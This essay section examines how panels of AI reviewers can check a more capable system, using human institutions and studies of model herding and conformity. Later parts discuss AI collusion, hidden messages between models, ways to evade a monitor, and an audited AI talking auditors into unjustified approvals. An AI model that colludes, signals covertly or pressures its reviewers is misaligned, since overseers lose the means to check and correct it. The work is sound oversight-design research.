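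In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (2015), Mahmoodi and colleagues had pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China make joint decisions about what they had seen. The two members gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight even when one was clearly better at the task. The better member therefore gave too much weight to their partner's opinion, while the worse member gave too little. This continued when the researchers told both members how accurate each had been, and when the pairs could earn money for correct joint answers.

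Weighting two estimates equally can make the combined estimate less accurate than it could be. Suppose A and B estimate how many days a new clearance step will delay an audit report. A's errors are typically about 10 days, B's are about 30, and their errors are independent. The best combination weights each estimate in proportion to 1 ÷ (typical error)², so A's estimate gets nine times the weight of B's.

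| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| A alone | 10.0 days |
| Nine parts A, one part B | 9.5 days |
| Equal weights | 15.8 days |
| 30% A, 70% B | 21.2 days |

B's estimate can still improve A's a little, but a plain average of the two is much less accurate than A's estimate alone. If B discounts A's advice and keeps 70% of the weight on its own estimate, the result is even less accurate, though still better than the 30-day error B would have made without advice.

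Baumann and Bonner report in *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?* (2013) that groups discuss information more thoroughly, weight it more appropriately and generally perform better when everyone knows who is expert in what. They had earlier worked with Reeshad Dalal on *The effects of member expertise on group decision-making and performance* (2002), which also studied how groups use their members' expertise.

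It is not clear why knowing who was better helped these groups but not Mahmoodi's pairs. The pairs may have found it awkward to admit, trial after trial, that one of them should decide. Peer reviewers never meet the author, so they can follow a famous name without that embarrassment. Another possible reason is that groups with several kinds of expert can divide the questions so that everyone still has something to contribute, while pairs doing a single visual task can't.

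Telling a group who its experts are and then giving the power to someone else is also risky. *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024) reports experiments in which groups had worse outcomes if they first learned how well each member had performed and the worst performer then received the power to decide. Giving the worst performer this power did not do the same damage when the group hadn't learned how members performed. In further studies, people who knew that power and performance didn't match thought the arrangement less fair and expected less success.

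A panel that gives B a veto over A has a similar mismatch, and everyone on it may know the test scores. But a veto is weaker than the power to decide, because B can only block A's proposal. The harm in the human groups could also occur among AI systems if it came from people ignoring good advice, but it may not if it came from resentment or loss of effort.

Language models can also either compromise with an expert or defer to one. The moon-landing teams compromised with their expert much as the human pairs did, while Nilayam's mathematics panels readily adopted a stronger model's answers. A panel may therefore need correcting for too much deference on one kind of question and too little on another.

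### A court that approved almost everything

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may monitor suspected foreign spies and terrorists inside the United States. It meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. In 2012 the government made 1,789 applications for electronic surveillance and withdrew one, and the court denied none. Critics called the court a rubber stamp.

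Reggie Walton, the court's presiding judge, explained in letters to the Senate in 2013 that these statistics cover only final applications. The government normally submits a draft first. The court's lawyers read it, ask questions and tell the government about a judge's concerns. The government can then revise the application or drop it before it enters the statistics. Between July and September 2013, 24.4% of applications changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions.

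If a court sends back 24 of 100 applications for revision and then approves all 100, its final approval rate is 100%. The share of applications that changed is better evidence of whether the court read them and whether its questions had any effect.

Still, nobody outside the process can tell how many of the changes prevented unjustified surveillance, or how many unjustified applications were approved without changes. The court also produced the count itself, and the count covers three months when the court was under unusual public scrutiny.

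The main weakness of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is that it relies on the government for the facts. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former campaign adviser to Donald Trump, contained at least 17 significant errors or omissions. The court had approved all four applications. Its judges knew at least as much law as the officials who wrote the applications, but legal skill would not have revealed facts that the officials had left out.

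B would be in the same position if it read only A's summary of the audit instruction. It could ask good questions about the forty pages and still never learn that the clearance step has no deadline. If B had the instruction itself, it could discover this without A's help.

### Learning from experts or deferring to them

Courts also depend on expert witnesses. *The Common Law Theory of Experts* (1993), by the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller, distinguishes two ways of using them. A court can *defer* to an expert by adopting the expert's conclusion, or the expert can *educate* the judge and jury until they understand the matter well enough to reach their own. Allen and Miller favour education, because a trial is supposed to rest on the reasoning of the people who give the verdict.

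Suppose an engineer testifies that a bridge collapsed because of metal fatigue. Jurors who defer accept this because the engineer is qualified. If the engineer explains how cracks spread and what marks they leave, the jurors can check photographs of the broken steel for those marks. If they find them, they have a reason to believe the explanation that would still hold if they later learned that the engineer had been paid to give it.

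Testers could check whether B has learned A's legal argument or only accepted its conclusion. After B has read A's assessment, they could change one detail of the instruction so that the argument no longer applies, and ask B to judge the new version alone. If B has learned the argument, it should reach a different verdict; otherwise it will probably repeat "harmless".

However, an expert who educates also decides what to teach. A could give B an accurate account of the data protection law and never mention the law on audits. B would then reason correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. Courts reduce this risk by letting the other side question the expert and call its own expert. Education also takes time, and some subjects are too difficult to teach during a trial. An explanation doesn't always educate, either. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, students judged mathematics answers no better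 after reading a model's explanations.

### Ministers and their officials

The German sociologist Max Weber described the same difficulty in government. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he compares a political leader to a dilettante facing an expert. The leader is formally in charge, but the officials are trained, know the files and stay when the leader leaves. This is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, but Weber thought officials also protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret.

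In his 1918 writings on parliament and government in Germany, Weber separates two kinds of knowledge that give officials power. One is technical expertise, such as knowledge of tax law. The other is information they have only because of their position, such as the contents of the ministry's files. A parliament can hire its own tax lawyers, but they won't know what is in files that only the ministry may open.

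Weber's remedy was a parliamentary right of inquiry. A committee could demand documents and question witnesses and experts under oath, with the responsible officials present. He expected committees to use this power rarely, because officials who knew an inquiry was possible would explain themselves without one. He also wanted a minority of members to be able to start an inquiry, since a majority that supports the government has little reason to expose it. The German constitution of 1919 required parliament to open an inquiry if a fifth of its members asked for one.

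The remedy removes the officials' control over information. Members of parliament remain less expert than the officials, but they may be able to use the information with the help of their own experts. The remedy works less well if the officials are also much better at reasoning about the files, because a committee can have every document and still miss what matters in them.

Weber's argument also applies to the content of the audit instruction. Under the clearance step, only officials would have information that the legislature now receives automatically. B might recognise this even if it could not follow A's legal analysis.

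### Conditions for a real check

Each of these institutions gave less expert people some protection against deference, but none gave them everything they needed.

| Condition | A case that had it | A case that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Own source of facts | First officers, who can read the instruments | The surveillance court, which relied on the government's account |
| Duty to speak | The pilot who isn't flying | A minister's colleagues, who can leave the matter to the minister |
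| Protection from reprisal | Peer reviewers, whose names journals usually hide from authors | First officers, who may fear offending the captain |
| Power to demand reasons | The surveillance court and Weber's committees | A minister whose officials keep the files secret |
| Power to stop the decision | The surveillance court | First officers, whom a captain can ignore |

No single condition was enough to prevent undue deference. First officers had their own instruments and a duty to speak, yet they did not challenge serious mistakes. Peer reviewers had little to fear from the authors but were still swayed by a famous name. The surveillance court could refuse any application, but it couldn't object to an omission it didn't know about.

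An independent source of facts applies most directly to AI systems. A government can give B the audit instruction, the statutes and the record of earlier reports without passing them through A. It would also have to check the search tools and databases, because B's research could still depend on A if A maintains the databases. This protection matters most if A is dishonest, because the other conditions help little if B is reasoning from false facts.

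A government can also easily write a duty to object into B's instructions, but B may not follow it. The duty could also have the opposite of its intended effect. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, critics that were rewarded more for objecting went on to object to correct solutions. B would instead need a duty to report the flaws it finds, and it would need to be tested on sound proposals as well as harmful ones.

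Protection from reprisal can matter even though B has no career to lose, because developers decide which models to keep and what behaviour to reward. If they replace reviewers that delay decisions, or train them to agree with A, the reviewers that remain will approve more, whether or not they feel fear. The human evidence for this condition is the weakest of the five, because the NTSB could only suggest that first officers feared offending captains.

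B can demand reasons more easily than people can, because A doesn't get tired of questions and B doesn't need to worry about looking foolish. But B may not be able to use the answers. A judge who asks why an official needs a wiretap can usually understand the reply, whereas A's reply to B might be another forty pages that B can't follow.

The human cases provide the least evidence about this last difficulty. A first officer is a trained pilot who may become a captain, the reviewers worked in the same field as the laureate, and the surveillance judges were skilled lawyers. They differed from the people they checked mostly in rank, reputation or access to information. A government can reduce such differences among AI systems by hiding names and giving access to files. Neither measure removes A's advantage if A can reason in ways B can't follow, and the human cases offer little evidence about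 how well B's check would work then.

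## Rules that keep a weaker reviewer's verdict independent

A government can also write rules about when the reviewers speak, what they see, who has to prove what, and whose refusal stops a decision. These rules are meant to ensure that whatever B notices affects the decision, though they don't make B more capable.

### Recording verdicts before anyone speaks

If reviewers vote one after another, a reviewer that sees the earlier votes may do best to ignore its own analysis, even without any pressure to conform. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) call this an *informational cascade* in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

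Suppose the audit instruction is as likely to be harmful as harmless, and B, C, D and E each analyse it correctly 65% of the time. They vote in that order, and each chooses the answer it thinks more likely:

1. B follows its own analysis and approves.
2. C approves if its analysis agrees with B's vote. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, so C tosses a coin. Suppose C approves.
3. D's analysis says "harmful", but the two approvals outweigh it. D puts the chance that the instruction is harmless at 55% and approves.
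4. E knows that D would have approved whatever its analysis said, so D's vote tells E nothing. E is in the same position as D was, and approves too.

All four reviewers approve a harmful instruction in about 24% of cases, compared with 1.5% if they voted without seeing one another's verdicts. Adding reviewers barely helps, because even an unlimited number voting in sequence would settle on the wrong answer 31% of the time.

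Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when the most accurate member decides first, everyone else follows, so a cascade starts at once if A votes first. They suggest that it may be better for the least accurate member to go first, since a well-informed member who speaks late can break a cascade. They doubt that this order would arise by itself, but a panel's rules could impose it. B, C, D and E could still start a cascade among themselves, so it is safer for all of them to record their verdicts before seeing any others.

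Reviewers should also record what they found in their analyses, not which answer they would bet on. If only 5% of instructions are harmful, a reviewer whose analysis is right 65% of the time should bet on "harmless" even when its analysis indicates "harmful", so a vote based on that bet would not show what the reviewer found.

Cascades are fragile because they rest on only a few members' information. One new piece of public evidence can end a cascade, even if that evidence is slightly weaker than a single member's own analysis. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of later theory, also reports that cascades are fragile and can lead to inaccurate decisions. If the panel had already approved the audit instruction, one outside check of the instruction's text might be enough to reopen the question.

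*Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) proves a similar result for language models that learn in sequence from one another's actions. After a finite time, they all act alike, regardless of what each privately observes. The proof assumes that the models update their beliefs in a particular way, so experiments are needed to find out whether real models herd like this.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with 168,480 simulated users. Each user chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 users chose independently, and the rest worked in 16 separate groups of 720, where they could see how many recommendations each song already had.

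Seeing the counts moved every model's recommendations away from its independent choices. When the songs were also sorted by popularity, the first 30 users' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did for all 13 models. In a similar experiment with people, later choices moved back towards independent tastes in 15 of 16 groups, but the models' choices did not consistently do so.

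More capable models herded less. When songs were listed by popularity, a model's benchmark score had a correlation of −0.85 with how far its choices moved from those it made independently. If the same holds for reviewers, sealed verdicts matter more for the weaker reviewer than for the stronger one. It may not hold, because each group contained copies of one model, the models exchanged no arguments, and choosing a song has no correct answer.

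*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite trend. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. Agreement alone is poor evidence of herding, because capable models might have reached the same answer separately, but the lack of correction is more worrying. The two studies used such different tasks that neither settles whether capable reviewers need this rule less.

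Letting weaker members speak first makes the group less accurate. *When Order Matters* (2026) compared debates in which a strong model spoke before two weak ones with debates in which it spoke after them. Speaking last reduced the strong model's influence on the final majority by 21 percentage points, and the group's answers became less accurate. The strong model also lost less influence when the capability gap was larger, so the rule limits A's influence least when A is far more capable than the other members.

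Sealed verdicts avoid some of this drawback if the panel still discusses the case afterwards. But the discussion could undo the benefit of sealing them, as in Nilayam's panels, where members often dropped correct answers they already had. The panel would have to keep a record of the original verdicts and require any reviewer that changes its verdict to explain why.

### Hiding the proposer and holding back its case

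A weaker reviewer's sealed verdict isn't independent if the reviewer has already read the most capable system's forty-page case. Under a stricter rule, the reviewer examines the instruction and records its objections before reading that case, which guards against persuasion. It then reads the case without the system's name on it, to guard against deference.

In discussions between models, the prompt usually labels each answer as the model's own or a peer's. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed those labels and showed the answers in random order. They then measured how often a model that disagreed with its peer adopted the peer's answer or kept its own.

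On medical exam questions, Qwen-32B adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. When the answers were unlabelled, it chose the peer's 51% of the time and its own 49%. The peer was a copy of the same model, so a model judging only the content should on average favour neither answer. Models gave too much weight to the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, and too much to their own in the other two.

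Removing the labels that showed who wrote each answer made Qwen-32B 64% less likely to give up a right answer to a wrong peer, but only 15% less likely to accept a correction. Accuracy still stayed largely the same across the models and tasks that Choi and colleagues compared. They had expected this, because removing the labels adds no evidence about which answer is right.

The labels that Choi and colleagues removed marked answers as "mine" or "a peer's", not as the most capable system's. They came closer to testing deference to a more capable system when they gave one model the role of doctor. Other models adopted the doctor's answers 52% of the time and a general assistant's 64%, and removing the labels cut both rates by a third. But the two roles were about equally accurate, so there was no real expert to follow. The paper leaves larger gaps in expertise to future work.

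Anonymity has a clear drawback when A is a real expert. If B can't tell A's answer from C's, it will tend to give them equal weight, even though A is right far more often. A government could reduce this problem by hiding names only while the reviewers form their verdicts, then weighting the votes by each reviewer's accuracy. A's style would be harder to hide than its name, as would the fact that only A writes forty-page assessments.

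The evidence for delaying A's case is less formal. Rohit Krishnan's blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Strange Loop Canon, 2026) describes a test in which one AI system made a decision and another audited it. The 150 cases concerned purchasing, exceptions to access rules and the disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In each case, some evidence supported the decision, but not enough to satisfy the written policy.

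In one kind of case, the audited system proposed certifying a model that had passed the overall test but performed poorly for some small businesses. When the auditor noticed the gap, the system conceded it but argued that certification was reasonable if the company disclosed the weakness and ran more tests later. Some auditors turned their objection into a caveat and approved the certification.

When the audited system could not reply, auditors wrongly approved none of 25 cases. When it could reply, auditors switched from objection to approval in 12% of cases, even though the system had supplied no new evidence. Reminding auditors to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish in place of evidence cut this rate to 4%.

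This is a blog post about a small test, not a peer-reviewed study. If the true failure rate without a reply were also 12%, 25 cases would contain no failures about 4% of the time. By design, no case had enough evidence to justify approval, so changing to approval was always a mistake. The test therefore can't measure how often a reply would correct an auditor that had objected wrongly.

That matters because B will sometimes be wrong. It might object to a missing deadline when an older statute sets one, and reading A's assessment might be the quickest way for B to learn this. B should therefore read A's case, but only after recording its objection. The panel might also withhold B's detailed notes from A. In Krishnan's test, the failures that remained after the reminder were mostly in cases where the audited system could read the auditor's full reasoning, which may have helped it address the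 exact point in doubt.

### Refusing what the reviewer cannot verify

Krishnan suggests a rule for the auditor's final verdict. After objecting that a requirement lacks support, the auditor may approve only if the audited system supplies evidence that meets the requirement, or if the auditor withdraws the requirement and explains why.

On the audit panel, this rule would put the burden of proof on A. B could keep objecting to the missing deadline until A pointed to a clause that set one. B wouldn't need to find the error in A's legal argument, so A couldn't win just by arguing better. The third premise of the case for parity is that a reviewer who can't judge a proposal must rely on A's arguments or standing. The rule contradicts this premise by letting B reject the proposal instead.

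Telling B to stand firm would be less useful. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) compared six ways of making models resist wrong peers on three sets of questions. The methods that increased resistance also made models less willing to accept correct answers. Conformity was highest where a model had no independent way to check its answer, and the paper concludes that a model needs such a check more than another instruction. The peers followed a script and each model responded once, so longer discussions might give different results. A burden of proof follows this advice only if B demands something it can check.

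Under this rule, the panel refuses some good proposals. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, B can verify 60% of the good ones, and 10% of the harmful ones pass B's checks. The panel then refuses 45 harmful proposals and 380 good ones. This is better than approving everything if approving a harmful proposal is more than about eight times as bad as refusing a good one.

If B is weaker and can verify only 20% of the good proposals, the panel refuses 760 good proposals to stop the same 45 harmful ones. The rule is then worthwhile only if a harmful approval is at least about 17 times as bad as a lost good proposal. The panel can apply the rule however wide the capability gap is, but it loses more good proposals as the gap widens. It loses the ones B finds hardest to understand, which may include those for which the government wanted a more capable system.

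A might reduce these losses by writing shorter proposals and proving them step by step. But then it would have an incentive to choose proposals that look easy to verify over better ones.

It's also hard to decide what should count as proof. Krishnan points out that his rule is very strict, because whoever writes it would have to foresee everything that might happen. He also notes that a new analysis of old facts can be a good reason to change one's mind. Nobody can prove that the audit instruction is harmless in every respect, so the panel could require A to prove specific claims, such as that a deadline exists, and refer the remaining questions to people.

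### A veto for each reviewer

If the panel decides by majority, the others can outvote a weaker reviewer that refuses to approve. A veto lets that reviewer stop the decision without convincing them, even if all the others have conformed. This works better than requiring the panel to talk until it agrees, which led judges in the minority to give way in Carro's experiments.

Suppose three independent reviewers each catch 40% of harmful proposals and refuse 10% of good ones. A harmful proposal gets past all three with probability 0.6³, or about 22%, so together they stop 78%. A good proposal gets past all three with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, so they refuse 27%. If two of them always follow the third, the group's rates fall to those of a single reviewer, 40% and 10%.

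The table adds a majority rule and assumes, as before, that 5% of proposals are harmful.

| Rule for three reviewers | Harmful proposals stopped | Good proposals refused | Harmful share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can veto, judging independently | 78% | 27% | 1.5% |
| Any one can veto, but all follow one reviewer | 40% | 10% | 3.4% |
| Two must refuse, judging independently | 35% | 3% | 3.4% |

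Three reviewers with independent vetoes stop 19 more harmful proposals in every 1,000 than a single reviewer does, but they also refuse 162 more good ones. The extra vetoes are worth having if approving a harmful proposal is more than about 8.5 times as bad as refusing a good one.

A veto prevents an objection from being overruled but doesn't make reviewers more likely to raise one. If they all defer to the most capable system, they will never use their vetoes. A veto rule therefore needs sealed verdicts, or something like them, to be effective.

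In *Federalist, no. 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US constitution, Madison had doubts about relying on an absolute veto. He thought the president might lack the firmness to use it against the legislature on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

Both problems could occur on the panel. If developers retrain reviewers that cause delays, B may learn to object less. If someone has compromised B, it could block an investigation into the head of government's office. A veto that suspends a decision and refers it to people would limit the damage, but those people must not be the ones who gave the disputed instruction. Referring the audit case back to the head of government's office would let that office overrule an objection to its own instruction.

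Madison also wanted each department to have "a will of its own". He thought the members of one department should have as little part as possible in appointing the members of another, and should not depend on them for their pay. Similarly, A should not choose, train or configure the systems that review it, or decide how much computing time they get. Madison allowed an exception for judges, because their job requires special qualifications and their permanent tenure soon makes them independent of whoever appointed them. A government that used A to help select skilled reviewers would need a comparable safeguard, such as barring A from replacing them later.

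### Dividing the strongest member

Madison accepts that the branches of government can't all have equal power to defend themselves. In a republic, he writes, the legislature "necessarily, predominates", so he would divide it into two houses that are elected differently, act on different principles, and are connected as little as their work allows. He would also strengthen the executive and suggests an alliance between it and the weaker house.

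For the panel, this would mean leaving B weak and dividing A. One instance of A might defend the audit instruction while another, with separate files, looked for ways the office could abuse it. B would keep its veto. The second instance would help B turn its doubts into objections that people could check, in a version of Madison's alliance.

Having a second instance of A, the most capable system, argue against the first preserves more of A's ability than having B, the weaker reviewer, refuse whatever it can't verify, because the second instance can follow A's most difficult arguments. This rule mainly guards against persuasion, since B hears an equally capable opponent. Training experiments with matched debaters give it some support. However, B must verify the opponent's claims instead of trusting them, and the second instance roughly doubles the amount of expensive computing.

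However, two instances of A are less separate than two houses of a legislature, because giving them different instructions is a much smaller change than giving politicians different voters. If F, an equally capable system from another developer, exists, setting it against A would come closer to what Madison had in mind.

Madison also relied on ambition to make officials defend their own department's powers. An AI system has no such motive unless its training or instructions give it one. If A and F both prefer outcomes that people would reject, making them equal could give A a capable ally.

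### Whether capable systems would collude

*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems capable enough to matter would probably collude. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to a few children trying to govern a city of sociopaths. At first, the children benefit from the sociopaths' fights with one another and can pay informers from a treasure chest, but the payments stop working once the sociopaths can take the chest.

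They also see a dilemma in choosing a monitor. One that is too weak will miss the tricks of the systems it watches, but one capable enough to see them may betray people too. They add that models can already send one another secret messages, even when developers trained them separately. More broadly, they object that extra systems complicate an arrangement and make it harder to see where it fails.

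Eric Drexler replies to this kind of objection in AI Prospects. He thinks collusion is hard if many participants must join, if a single defector can ruin it, and if the participants have different histories and aims. It is harder still if they can exchange little information, make isolated decisions and know little about their situation. The audit panel as first described meets few of these conditions:

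| Condition that hinders collusion | The audit panel | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Many participants | Five systems | Add specialists for law, records and past abuses |
| One defector can ruin it | Not if a majority decides | Give each reviewer a veto |
| Different histories and aims | Possibly one developer and one task | Use several developers and reward some systems for finding real flaws |
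| Little communication | Open discussion | Collect sealed verdicts on a short form |
| Isolated decisions | The same systems meet repeatedly | Keep no memory between cases |
| Little shared knowledge | Each knows who the others are | Hide names |

These changes also have drawbacks. Members can't correct one another without discussion, and B can't learn how A has misled it before if it has no memory.

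Adding reviewers helps little if they are copies of one model, because copies would tend to stay silent in the same cases. They may be able to coordinate without exchanging messages, since each can predict what the others will do.

Secret messages weaken Drexler's case, but a panel can limit them by replacing long assessments with a short form. A forty-page assessment could easily hide a signal, while a form that allows only "approve" or "refuse" and one of 200 clause numbers carries less than nine bits of information. Repeated decisions could still add up to a longer message, and the form would also prevent a reviewer from explaining an unusual objection.

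The monitor dilemma is less serious if a capable system finds the flaw and a weaker one can check it, as B could if F pointed out the missing deadline. The objection is strongest for flaws that only the most capable systems can detect, because if none of them reports the flaw, nobody else will know that anything is missing.

Drexler developed his argument for systems that answer questions, which people can run separately on a series of problems with fixed models. The argument fits the five systems in the audit case less well, because they help to run a government and so have lasting responsibilities and can affect what people find out. Yudkowsky and Soares are most concerned about systems that could seize control, and they give less reason to think that weaker systems with conflicting aims would agree on what to do or trust one another to do it.

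The treasure chest is a problem even for those weaker systems. F has a reason to expose A only while people can reward F or act on its report. If the panel approves the audit instruction and similar ones after it, fewer people will be able to do either, so F will gain less by reporting the next one.
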